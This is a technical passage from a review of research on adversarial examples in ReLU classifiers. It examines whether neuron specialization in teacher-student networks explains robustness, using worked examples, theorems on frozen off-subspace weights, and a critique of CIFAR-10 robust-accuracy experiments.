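$$\mathbf{w}_k = \mathbf{w}^*_j + \epsilon_{\text{in}} \mathbf{u}^{\text{in}}_k + \epsilon_{\text{out}} \mathbf{u}^{\text{out}}_k.$$

The unit vector $\mathbf{u}^{\text{in}}_k$ lies in the data subspace, and $\mathbf{u}^{\text{out}}_k$ is perpendicular to that subspace. The numbers $\epsilon_{\text{in}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ are the in-plane and out-of-plane deviations. A student neuron is perfectly specialized if both are zero.

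Suppose an input has three values. The first two vary between −1 and 1, and the third is 0 in all training data, like a corner pixel that never changes, so the data lie on a plane. The teacher has two neurons with incoming weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and outgoing weights 1 and −1, and a positive output means "cat". The student's neurons have incoming weights (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −1) and the same outgoing weights. Whenever the third value is 0, the two networks have the same activations and outputs, so every best correlation on the training data is 1.

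On the input (0.6, 0.5, 0), the teacher and the student both output 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, which means "cat". An attacker changes the third value to −0.06. The teacher doesn't use that value, so it still outputs 0.1. The student's first neuron drops to 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 and its second rises to 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56, so its output is −0.08, which means "dog".

In this example, both student neurons have an in-plane deviation of 0, and their out-of-plane deviations are 2 and 1. But Yang and colleagues scale every weight vector to length 1 before they compute the deviations. The first student neuron becomes (0.45, 0, 0.89), and subtracting the teacher's (1, 0, 0) gives an in-plane deviation of 0.55, even though the neuron's in-plane weights matched the teacher's exactly before scaling. A large out-of-plane error therefore also raises the measured in-plane deviation.

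### Weights that training does not reach

The student's third weights could come from the random starting values. At each training step, a neuron's incoming weights change by a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The third value of every training input is 0, so the third weight keeps its starting value.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, worked out how much damage these frozen weights do. They studied networks with $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons that learn to separate two classes. The data lie in a subspace that leaves out $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions. Each incoming weight starts as a random number with variance $1/d$, and the outgoing weights stay fixed at $1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. If $k$ neurons are active on a data point $\mathbf{x}_0$, then with probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$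 the part of the gradient of the output $N$ that points out of the subspace has length

$$\big\| \Pi_{\perp} \nabla N(\mathbf{x}_0) \big\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{\ell}{2d}}.$$

In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions reportedly account for 95% of the variation. If the images lay exactly in the subspace spanned by those 216 directions and half of the neurons were active, the bound would be 0.48. If the gradient also stayed constant, a step of about 2 out of the subspace would be enough to change the output by 1. For comparison, a typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of around 30.

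A gradient describes a network's behaviour only very close to a point, so Melamed and colleagues also proved that an adversarial example exists. Their attack adds up the frozen weights of all neurons that push the output towards the wrong class and subtracts those of the others. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a step in the resulting direction raises every neuron in the first group without raising any in the second. The direction is the same for every input, but the step length varies.

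This second theorem is too loose to give a realistic attack size. In the CIFAR-10 case, if a quarter of the neurons are active and push towards the wrong class, the theorem guarantees success only with a step 47 times the size of the output. For an output of 1, that step is longer than the image vector. The proof also requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons here. Melamed and colleagues call this condition a limitation of their proof technique. In experiments, they found the same kind of weakness in networks outside the theory, including deeper ones.

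Yang and colleagues show that the out-of-plane weights could have any value after training, and Melamed and colleagues show that these weights keep their starting values. The latter result does not require a teacher, and when there is one, it applies equally to specialized neurons, which match a teacher neuron within the subspace, and to neurons that match none.

It also suggests simple remedies. Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on images of handwritten digits that they had reduced to a 32-dimensional subspace of the original 784 dimensions. When they shrank the first layer's starting weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks that left the subspace needed larger changes to fool the network, but attacks confined to the subspace were almost unaffected.

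The other remedy is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Training data do not counteract this shrinkage outside the subspace, so after $t$ steps the frozen weights have shrunk by a factor of $(1 - \eta\lambda)^t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) proves that this formula is exact for the first layer, for any loss and any number of later layers. With a typical learning rate of 0.1 and decay of 0.0005, both held constant, 2% of the starting weight would remain after 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. *Spectral Adapter* (2024) considers three-dimensional data on a plane, much like the example above, and finds that with any amount of weight decay, the optimal neurons lie entirely in the plane.

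Researchers routinely train image classifiers with weight decay, and these classifiers are still easy to fool, so frozen starting weights can't be the whole explanation. One reason may be that real images vary slightly in the remaining directions, so training changes those weights, but slowly. For a single linear neuron trained on squared error, the error in each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the variance of the data in that direction, so a direction with 10,000 times less variance takes 10,000 times as many steps to learn. Images also lie near curved surfaces rather than flat ones, and Melamed and colleagues leave the curved case open.

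Adversarial training addresses the cause of this vulnerability by giving the network inputs outside the subspace. According to Yang and colleagues, it works because attacked inputs thicken the data in their thin directions, which increases $r$ and tightens the bound in Theorem 2. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) gives a similar explanation. If we surround every data point with a small ball of possible attacks, the data have as many dimensions as the input, and the gap that made off-subspace attacks possible disappears. In practice, adversarial training uses only a few points in each ball. The same paper finds that standard networks are also vulnerable to changes within the data's own directions, a weakness that thickening the data would not obviously fix.

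Salvatore and colleagues propose a different link between dimension and robustness. They found that the set of all inputs a network confidently assigns to a class has fewer dimensions in more robust networks. This does not fit easily with the example of the plane, where the teacher is safe from off-plane attacks because its output does not depend on the third value. For the same reason, the teacher also classifies inputs arbitrarily far from the data as cats.

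### Are unmatched neurons to blame?

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that unmatched neurons are the source of the weakness, and they repeat this when they discuss their experiments. The argument so far doesn't support that hypothesis, because both neurons in the example match the teacher perfectly on the data and the student is still easy to fool. Corollary 1 even seems to count against it, since a neuron with tiny outgoing weights can hardly affect the output.

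The two claims can both be true if unmatched neurons work in pairs. Suppose we give the student two more neurons, with incoming weights (1, 1, 0.5) and (1, 1, −0.5) and outgoing weights 10 and −10. Neither resembles a teacher neuron. Their contributions cancel exactly on the plane. On the attacked input (0.6, 0.5, −0.06), their activations are 1.07 and 1.13, so together they lower the output by another 0.6, more than three times the damage from the two matched neurons. Corollary 1 does not apply, because it requires an unmatched neuron to differ from every other student neuron too. In a footnote, Yang and colleagues leave pairs of unmatched neurons with strong outgoing weights to future work.

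Such pairs may be common. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) describes solutions in which the incoming weights of two or more neurons grow closer together while their outgoing weights grow without limit. Training had a substantial probability of ending up in one of these solutions on every data set tested. For the output to stay finite, the large outgoing weights must nearly cancel. If the incoming weights differ slightly outside the data subspace, the outgoing weights will amplify the difference.

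The corollary can also fail to constrain a single unmatched neuron. Its proof uses only the part of the neuron's incoming weights that lies in the data subspace, so it limits only the outgoing weight multiplied by the length of that part. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (0.01, 0, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1 adds at most 0.01 to the output on the training data, but a step of 0.06 off the plane can raise its contribution by 0.06.

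The sorted best-correlation curve leaves out all of these neurons. If low curves do go with low robustness, the theory explains this only indirectly. A student that has copied the teacher poorly may also have more neurons of these kinds, or larger errors in the neurons that partly match.

### Correct outputs without matching neurons

The matching theorem also has a gap, because a kink shows where a neuron's boundary is but not which side the neuron is active on. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021), in *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network*, point out that a ReLU student can have zero loss and still contain neurons that match no teacher neuron.

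For example, a teacher could have two inputs and three neurons whose weight vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so that they add up to zero. The student has the same three vectors with all signs reversed, and all outgoing weights in both networks are 1. Because $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$ for any number $z$, the difference between the two outputs is the sum of the teacher's weight vectors times the input, which is zero. The student therefore agrees with the teacher on every input, and no attack can make their outputs differ. But no student neuron points in the same direction as a teacher neuron, and for normally distributed inputs, each neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the other network is only about 0.43. This example contradicts the condition $\lambda > 0$ in Theorem 1, which the proof does not establish. A student can therefore be robust relative to its teacher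 without high specialization.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which gives a reversed neuron the same output as the original. Zero loss then forces every student neuron to match. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) describes a similar guarantee for certain smooth activation functions without symmetries. With unlimited data and zero loss, every teacher neuron must have at least one copy in the student.

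These guarantees hold at zero loss, and a low loss is weaker evidence that the student's neurons match the teacher's. Zhou and colleagues consider one teacher neuron and a student neuron whose direction is off by a small angle $\delta$. The loss is then proportional to $\delta^2$. If two student neurons are off by $\delta$ on opposite sides, their errors largely cancel, and the loss is proportional to $\delta^3$. A student with spare neurons can therefore reach a very low loss while its individual neurons are still noticeably off.

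### From the theorems to real training

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their condition on the gradient is stronger than ordinary convergence. Training usually makes the average gradient small, while the theorems require it to be small at each of infinitely many points. Tian proved a version for finite data. The number of inputs it needs is $K^{5/2} d^2$ divided by the error allowed in the weights, up to an unspecified constant, plus slightly shifted copies of each input. The first layers in Yang and colleagues' experiments have $K = 95$ neurons in total and $d = 27$ inputs per patch. An error of 0.1 would therefore require at least 640 million inputs, and the gradient on each would have to be below about four millionths of $\alpha_{jk}$. These conditions are sufficient, so matching may well happen under much weaker ones, as it did in Tian's experiments.

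A small gradient does not always mean that training has nearly finished, either. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a classifier with two ReLU neurons and two training points, −1 and 1. Each neuron soon specializes, becoming active on only one of the points. The most robust decision threshold is 0, halfway between the points. The network approaches it, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This network learns from class labels, whereas the matching theorems assume that the student learns from the teacher's exact outputs.

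The theorems of Yang and colleagues also apply only to networks with one hidden layer, while their experiments use networks with four or five convolutional layers. In deeper networks, $\alpha_{jk}$ changes from input to input because neurons in later layers switch on and off. Tian extended the matching theorem to deep networks, but only for the lowest layer, and the number of inputs it requires grows exponentially with depth. For curves from higher layers, the only evidence of matching is experimental.

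The teacher-student setting treats the teacher's answer as correct, which affects what this argument implies about robustness. In the example of the plane, an attacker could also change (0.6, 0.5, 0) to (0.54, 0.56, 0). The teacher's and student's outputs both fall from 0.1 to −0.02, so both networks now answer "dog". By the usual standard, the student has been fooled, because the picture still shows a cat, but in the teacher-student setting "dog" is now the right answer.

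Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversarial example. An oracle-adversarial example maximizes the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs on the changed input, while a data-adversarial example maximizes the student's error relative to the original label. The theory concerns the first kind. Their actual teacher probably relies on non-robust features. A student that perfectly copied all of its neurons, in-plane and out-of-plane, would have no oracle-adversarial examples, but it would be exactly as easy to fool as the teacher.

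## Experiments comparing the curves with robust accuracy

Yang and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training students of the same teacher in different ways, attacking them, and comparing their robust accuracy with their sorted best-correlation curves. They report that students with higher curves were more robust, except for one student trained on images rebuilt from robust features. They measured robust accuracy only on CIFAR-10, using the small four-layer networks described earlier.

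### Agreement with the teacher

To build the oracle-adversarial examples introduced earlier, an attacker compares the student with the teacher on the changed input:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathbf{x}'), f^*(\mathbf{x}')\big).$$

For data-adversarial examples, the ordinary kind, the attacker uses the original label $y$ instead:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathbf{x}'), y\big).$$

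To find an oracle-adversarial example, the attacker computes gradients through both networks, because the teacher's output also changes with the input. The ordinary attack leaves out the teacher, in effect assuming that the teacher's output is constant within $\varepsilon$ of the image.

The two attacks can change the same input differently. In the earlier example of data on a plane, the teacher outputs $x_1 - x_2$ and the student outputs $x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3$, with a positive output meaning "cat". For the input (0.6, 0.5, 0) and a limit of 0.06 per value, the data-adversarial example is (0.54, 0.56, −0.06). It lowers the student's output to −0.20 and the teacher's to −0.02, so both models classify it as "dog" and the student is still correct by the teacher's standard. An oracle attack changes only the third value, because changing the first two moves both outputs equally.

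Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, recommend judging a classifier by the true label of the changed input, as an oracle attack does. They show that this can give a very different result from checking whether the classifier's answer changed. Suppose that inputs are strings of on/off values and the true rule answers "yes" if two particular values are on. A learned rule answers "yes" only if those two and 18 others are on. On random inputs, an attacker has to flip about ten values on average to change the learned rule's answer, but never more than three to make it wrong about the changed input. If the true rule also requires all 20 values to be on, changing the learned rule's answer still takes about ten flips on average, but no number of flips makes it wrong.

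Researchers can seldom apply this standard because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, they usually have no labels for changed inputs. A teacher supplies those labels, but the student is then only "robust with respect to the teacher", as Ma and Ying (2020) put it in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness Requires An Active Teacher*.

Yang and colleagues use the teacher in the same way to explain how a network in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment could learn from slightly changed images with seemingly wrong labels. Another trained network had given the changed images those labels. If we treat that network as the teacher, every label is correct, and the new network has learned from its teacher on unusual inputs.

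Robust accuracy in these experiments is the share of attacked images on which the student's top class matches the teacher's. A student that always matched its teacher would score 100%, even if the teacher got some images wrong, so these scores can't be compared with ordinary benchmark scores. The 98 adversarially trained networks that Bunzel surveyed average 53.44% on CIFAR-10 against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size 8/255, and the best reaches about 75%. One of Yang and colleagues' students, a far smaller network, scores 88.20%.

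The attack may also inflate the scores. It maximizes the $\ell_2$ distance between the two networks' logits, the numbers they assign to the ten classes. In the example of the plane, raising the third value by 0.06 and lowering it by 0.06 both open a gap of 0.18 between student and teacher. Lowering it changes the student's answer to "dog", but raising it only strengthens the answer "cat". The attack could therefore end with the harmless change, and the image would count as a success for the student.

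### Adversarial training against standard training

For adversarial training, Yang and colleagues generated oracle-adversarial examples with 40 steps of $\ell_\infty$ PGD, a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 10/255. They trained students for 50 to 300 epochs (passes through the training images) and compared them with a student given standard training on the teacher's logits for 300 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. CW is an optimization-based attack named after Carlini and Wagner, and the transfer attack uses adversarial examples built against a separately trained network.

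| Attack | Adversarial, 50 epochs | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | Standard, 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD | 78.79 | 84.02 | 87.57 | 88.01 | 88.20 | 74.39 |
| $\ell_2$ PGD | 91.85 | 95.98 | 96.21 | 95.95 | 96.31 | 94.01 |
| $\ell_1$ PGD | 92.30 | 96.18 | 96.56 | 96.36 | 96.59 | 94.51 |
| FGSM | 90.65 | 95.18 | 95.55 | 94.87 | 95.28 | 91.12 |
| CW | 78.89 | 91.50 | 91.96 | 94.52 | 92.63 | 86.19 |
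| Transfer | 43.14 | 45.31 | 46.06 | 46.68 | 46.99 | 43.48 |

The adversarially trained students had higher curves than the standard student. Their in-plane and out-of-plane deviations in the first layer were also much smaller, and dropped mostly in the first few epochs. From 100 epochs on, these students were more robust under all six attacks, as the hypothesis predicts.

The student with 50 epochs of adversarial training fits less well. It did better than the student with 300 epochs of standard training only under $\ell_\infty$ PGD, the attack used in training, although Yang and colleagues write that adversarial training surpasses 300 epochs of standard training after only 50. Under the other five attacks, the standard student did better, by 7.30 points under CW. The early drop in the 50-epoch student's deviations suggests that it already had the higher curves. If so, the curves predicted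 the wrong order for five of the six attacks.

Adversarial training added little robustness after 150 epochs. Between 150 and 300 epochs, the score under $\ell_\infty$ PGD rose by 0.63 points and the FGSM score fell by 0.27. Yang and colleagues evaluated each student several times, and their variances correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for $\ell_\infty$ PGD at both 150 and 300 epochs. The last three students are therefore about equally robust, so comparing them provides little evidence about whether higher curves go with greater robustness. The variances come only from repeated attacks on the same students, so they don't show how much the scores would vary among students trained from different starting weights.

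### A transfer attack that beats PGD

The low scores in the last row of the table suggest that all the other scores may overstate robustness. PGD is a white-box attack, which uses the gradients of the network under attack, while a transfer attack is a black-box attack, which does not. An attacker with access to the gradients can also use any black-box method, so *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that white-box attacks should outperform black-box ones. Here the transfer attack was more effective, leaving agreement with the teacher at 43% to 47%, while $\ell_\infty$ PGD left it at 74% to 88%.

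According to *Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020), this pattern indicates gradient masking, in which a network's misleading gradients weaken the white-box attack. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, screens networks for a discrepancy of more than 0.15 between the two kinds of attack. The gap in these experiments is 31 to 42 percentage points. Another check recommended in *Stylized Adversarial Defense* gives no sign of gradient masking, since multi-step PGD did more damage than single-step FGSM to every student.

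The gap could have other causes. PGD was set to widen the distance between logits, which may have led it to harmless changes. The transfer attack may have used a larger limit, since Yang and colleagues state only the size of the attack used in training. They may also have scored the transferred images against the teacher's original answers. Adversarial examples often work on several networks, so many of these images probably change the teacher's answer too, and a student that matched its teacher would then score lower.

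If the limit and the scoring were the same for both attacks, no student's true robust accuracy could be above 47%. The advantage of 300 epochs of adversarial training over standard training would shrink from 13.81 points under PGD to 3.51. The five adversarially trained students would still rank in order of training time, but the evidence for a large effect would be much weaker.

### Logits, labels and training time

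Yang and colleagues also compared two kinds of standard training. In logit training, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's ten class scores by reducing the squared distance between them. In label training, it learns only which class the teacher ranks first. The robust accuracies, in percent, were:

| Standard training | 50 epochs | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 23.12 | 30.72 | 36.72 | 48.52 | 62.77 |
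| Labels | 19.08 | 20.81 | 22.34 | 23.42 | 25.79 |

Both the curves and robust accuracy rose with training time, and logit training produced higher curves in all layers. Students trained on labels and on logits for the same number of epochs provide the clearest comparison in the study, because their inputs and network size are also the same. Even after 300 epochs, the student trained on labels was less robust than the one trained on logits for 100. A label gives the student one of ten answers for each image, while logits also show how close the teacher came to choosing each of the other nine.

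However, the deviations do not fit the theory well. Logit training reduced both the in-plane and the out-of-plane deviations. Label training reduced only the out-of-plane deviation, apparently by more than logit training did. The students trained on labels were still less robust, so errors outside the data subspace can't explain the difference in robustness between the two methods. Yang and colleagues conclude from these experiments that unspecialized neurons with large in-plane deviations cause adversarial examples, whereas their theory pointed to out-of-plane errors.

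The student with 300 epochs of logit training scores 62.77% here but 74.39% under $\ell_\infty$ PGD in the comparison of six attacks. The training description is the same, and Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference of 11.62 points. They may have retrained the student or changed the attack. The score for 150 epochs of adversarial training also varies. It is 87.57% in the comparison of six attacks, 87.18% in the in-plane comparison and 84.07% alongside the confidence-calibrated students. We can therefore compare students within one set of results, but small differences between sets are not meaningful.

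### In-plane and out-of-plane attacks

The theory distinguishes errors within the data subspace from errors outside it, so Yang and colleagues tried to train against each separately. They ran the usual $\ell_\infty$ PGD attack twice on every image from different random starting points. They labelled the result closer to the data subspace "in-plane" and the other "out-of-plane", then trained one student on each kind for 150 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

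| Adversarial training | In-plane attack | Out-of-plane attack | Standard attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-plane | 88.86 | 89.18 | 89.28 |
| Out-of-plane | 83.11 | 83.54 | 83.60 |
| Standard | 86.87 | 87.28 | 87.18 |

Yang and colleagues infer that in-plane attacks can be more severe. The in-plane attack produced the lowest score for each student, but by less than half a point, which is no more than the standard deviation of about 0.5 points between repeated evaluations of the comparable student in the first experiment. The attacks also don't fully match their labels. Neither attack stays within the subspace or avoids it, and two runs of the same attack may end up at almost the same distance from it.

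The differences between the students are larger. The in-plane student was about 5.7 points more accurate than the out-of-plane student under every attack, and its deviations were smaller both inside and outside the subspace, so the more specialized student was again the more robust one. It is odd that training with the two attacks produced such different students, since the attacks have almost identical effects on a finished student. Either small differences between the attacks add up over 150 epochs, or students trained in the same way can differ by several points. Training several students of each kind would show which.

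The result also offers little support for the idea that adversarial training works by adding inputs outside the data subspace. If it did, the attacks that went further outside it should have reduced the out-of-plane deviation more, but they reduced it less.

### Noise, augmentation and a fifth layer

Random noise is a simpler way to add variation in every direction. Yang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each input value during logit training. For an image with 3,072 values, this noise has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 5.5, more than twice the largest possible $\ell_2$ norm of an $\ell_\infty$ attack at 10/255. Students trained with noise had smaller in-plane and out-of-plane deviations than students trained without it, as Theorem 2 would suggest.

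Ordinary data augmentation had a similar effect on specialization. Adding random crops, horizontal flips and rotations to standard training raised the mean best correlation and lowered the ratio of unspecialized to specialized neurons. Adversarial training for 300 epochs also did better than standard training on both measures.

These two experiments test only part of the hypothesis. They show that more varied inputs lead to more specialization, but Yang and colleagues don't report robust accuracy for the students trained with noise or augmentation. Those results would have been useful because these students never see an attack during training. If their higher specialization came with more robustness, we could no longer attribute the link to training against the test attack.

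Yang and colleagues also added a fifth convolutional layer with 64 neurons to see whether the results depended on the four-layer design. Adversarial training again produced higher curves in the three layers they show (the first, third and fifth) and smaller deviations in the first layer. They do not report robust accuracy for this network either.

### Confidence-calibrated training

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, proposed a different defence. Their network learns to be less confident the more an attacker has changed an image, so that it can reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. For an image with label $y$ and a change $\delta$, the network's training target is

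$$\tilde{\mathbf{y}} = \lambda\,\mathbf{e}_y + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\Big(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right)^{\rho}.$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_y$ gives all the probability to the correct class, $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and $K$ is the number of classes. The setting $\rho$ controls how fast confidence should fall. When the change is a tenth of the permitted size, the weight $\lambda$ on the correct class is 0.59 for $\rho = 5$, 0.35 for $\rho = 10$ and 0.12 for $\rho = 20$. At the full size, $\lambda$ is zero and every class gets a probability of 10%.

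Yang and colleagues adapted the method to the teacher-student setting by searching for the change that produces the largest gap between the student's and the teacher's logits on any one class. They trained three students for 150 epochs each. Robust accuracy was 47.25% for $\rho = 5$, 52.04% for $\rho = 10$ and 49.33% for $\rho = 20$, compared with 84.07% for plain adversarial training. The curves were in the same order as the robust accuracies, with plain adversarial training highest and $\rho = 5$ lowest.

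The match in order is weak evidence, because the three confidence-calibrated students would fall into the same order by chance one time in six even if the curves had nothing to do with robustness. Their scores span only 4.79 points, and each setting has a single student. Plain adversarial training scores more than 30 points higher than all three, but there is a simple explanation for this. On strongly attacked images, the confidence-calibrated target is equal probability for all classes, whatever the teacher outputs, so these students learn to depart from the teacher on the kind of image that the test uses. Yang and colleagues also suggest that this inconsistency may account for the gap.

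The test also does not measure what the method is meant to achieve, which is robustness after low-confidence inputs are rejected, because it counts the students' agreement with a teacher on every image. Stutz and colleagues set the rejection threshold to keep 99% of the correctly classified unmodified images. With this threshold, their CIFAR-10 network had a robust error of 68.4% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.03, somewhat worse than the 59.9% of a network trained only on adversarial examples. Against $\ell_2$ attacks of size 2, which neither network had seen in training, its error was 52.2%, compared with 98.3% for the other network.

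### What else could link the curves to robustness

The study's abstract states that specialization "correlates strongly with model robustness". The study supports this by comparing the order of the plotted curves with the order of the robust accuracies. The main text gives no correlation coefficient between specialization and robustness across networks.

It does give a Pearson correlation between in-plane deviation and normalized correlation for pairs of teacher and student neurons in the first layer, and this is strongly negative. But these are two measures of nearly the same thing. If the data varied equally in every direction of the subspace, there were no ReLU and both weight vectors had length 1 and lay in the subspace, the in-plane deviation would follow directly from the correlation $\rho_{kj}$:

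$$\epsilon_{\text{in}} = \sqrt{2(1-\rho_{kj})}.$$

A correlation of 0.9 would mean a deviation of 0.45, and a correlation of 0.8 would mean a deviation of 0.63. The strong relationship confirms that the curves measure how closely the neurons match on ordinary data, but it provides no evidence about attacks.

The study has robust accuracies for about 20 combinations of training method and duration, besides the student trained on robust features. These may come from as few as eight training runs, if the shorter durations are checkpoints from longer runs. All the students have the same architecture and learned from CIFAR-10 images. With so few independent cases, a correlation coefficient would not have been very informative.

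Training time is a confounder. A student that trains longer copies its teacher better in many respects, so anything that improves with training will rise alongside robust accuracy, whether or not it affects robustness. Comparing students at a fixed number of epochs only partly avoids this problem. Standard training on logits was still improving quickly at 300 epochs and had gained 14.25 points in the last 100, while adversarial training had levelled off. An epoch of adversarial training also requires about 41 times as many gradient computations, 40 for the attack and one for the weights. By that count, 50 epochs of adversarial training correspond to about 2,050 epochs of standard training.

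Ordinary accuracy could also explain part of the pattern. Yang and colleagues don't report how often each student agreed with the teacher on unmodified images. The student trained on logits for 300 epochs probably agreed on at least 94.51% of them, its score under the weakest attack. Students trained for only 50 epochs or only on labels could have agreed much less often, and their low robust accuracy might then reflect mistakes they would make without any attack.

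Ma and Ying suggest more broadly that adversarial examples arise because a student can't get enough information about the teacher from the training data. Logits contain more information than labels, and attacked images show how the teacher behaves outside the ordinary data, so both should help a student match the teacher's neurons and outputs. Specialization and robustness could then rise together without one causing the other. The earlier student with reversed neurons had the teacher's exact outputs but no matching neurons, which shows that a student can be as robust as its teacher without specializing.

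This explanation suggests that robust accuracy might be predicted more simply, without looking inside either network, by measuring how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's on new images with a little random noise. If this measure predicted robust accuracy as well as the curves do, measuring individual neurons would add nothing to the prediction. Yang and colleagues did not make this comparison.

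## One neuron per cluster or an average of clusters

In the teacher-student experiments, the more specialized students had often also trained longer or learned from more informative outputs, so it is hard to tell what made them robust. We can avoid this problem in a simpler setting where the data fall into clusters and a neuron is specialized if its weights point towards the centre of one cluster. We can write down one network with specialized neurons and another with mixed ones, check that both classify ordinary inputs correctly, and calculate how much an input must change before each network misclassifies it.

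### Data in clusters

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, use $k$ cluster centres $\boldsymbol\mu_1, \dots, \boldsymbol\mu_k$. Each centre has length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, and all centres are perpendicular to each other. Some clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. To generate an input, we pick a cluster $j$ at random and add Gaussian noise to its centre:

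$$\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol\mu_j + \boldsymbol\xi, \qquad \boldsymbol\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, I_d).$$

The training data include each input's class but not its cluster. Similarly, photographs labelled only "vehicle" might form separate clusters of trucks, ships and airplanes.

Our example has ten clusters, five in each class. Each input has 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Each cluster centre is a vector of length about 55.4. The noise vector is about as long, but its typical size is only 1 in any one of the 3,072 directions, so the clusters are easy to tell apart.

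Two centres are $\sqrt{2d} \approx 78.4$ apart, so an attacker who moves an input halfway towards a centre of the opposite class changes it by about 39.2. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that for this kind of data, attacks of that size make every classifier fail on at least as large a share of inputs as the smaller class makes up, which is half in the example. They also show that a classifier that assigns each input to the class of its nearest centre can withstand attacks of nearly that size.

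### Two accurate networks

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, constructed a robust network with one neuron per cluster. In the version of Li, Pan and colleagues, who call this solution feature decoupling, the output is proportional to

$$f_{\text{FD}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{j \in J_+} \max\Big(0,\ \boldsymbol\mu_j \cdot \mathbf{x} - \frac{d}{2}\Big) - \sum_{j \in J_-} \max\Big(0,\ \boldsymbol\mu_j \cdot \mathbf{x} - \frac{d}{2}\Big),$$

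where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the sets of positive and negative clusters. On an input from cluster 1, a positive cluster, $\boldsymbol\mu_1 \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is about 3,072 and the first neuron outputs about 1,536. The noise moves the other products by only about 55, far below the threshold of 1,536, so the other neurons output zero. An attacker can reduce the output to zero by removing half of $\boldsymbol\mu_1$, a change of 27.7. To make the output negative, the attacker must also add half of a negative centre, which brings the total to 39.2.

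The other solution is feature averaging. It needs only two neurons, one for each class:

$$f_{\text{FA}}(\mathbf{x}) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j \in J_+}\boldsymbol\mu_j \cdot \mathbf{x}\Big) - \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j \in J_-}\boldsymbol\mu_j \cdot \mathbf{x}\Big).$$

On an input from cluster 1, the positive neuron outputs about 3,072. The noise moves each neuron's weighted sum by about 124, so the network almost never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs. But an attacker can subtract a tenth of every positive centre and add a tenth of every negative centre. The positive neuron's output then falls by 5 × 307.2 = 1,536, the negative neuron's output rises by the same amount, and the two cancel. The ten small changes are perpendicular, so their combined length is only

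$$\sqrt{10} \times \frac{\sqrt{d}}{10} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} \approx 17.5.$$

Noise shifts the length of the change an attacker needs by about 1 in either direction, so a change of length 20 fools the network on nearly every input. The same change works for all inputs of a class. The four-input linear classifier from the beginning has the same weakness, with single input values in place of cluster centres.

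For clusters, the counterpart of the sorted best-correlation curve is a best-alignment curve, which shows the highest cosine between each centre and any neuron's weights. The feature-decoupling network's curve is flat at 1. In the feature-averaging network, a neuron's weights are the sum of five perpendicular centres, so the curve is flat at $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.447$. The feature-decoupling network, which has the higher curve, withstands input changes 2.2 times as large, and this ratio grows with the number of clusters.

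Unlike the weakness from frozen weights discussed earlier, this one does not require the data to be constant in some direction. The noise covers every direction, and the attack stays within the subspace that the cluster centres span.

### How training arrives at averages

Frei and colleagues proved that training leads to a fragile network even though a robust one exists. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on networks with one hidden layer. Their proof uses earlier results by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Once such a network classifies all training inputs correctly with a low enough loss, its weights keep growing, but their direction converges to a stationary point of the problem

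$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i f_\theta(\mathbf{x}_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every training input } i,$$

where $\theta$ contains all of the network's weights. In other words, training tends towards networks that separate the classes with small weights.

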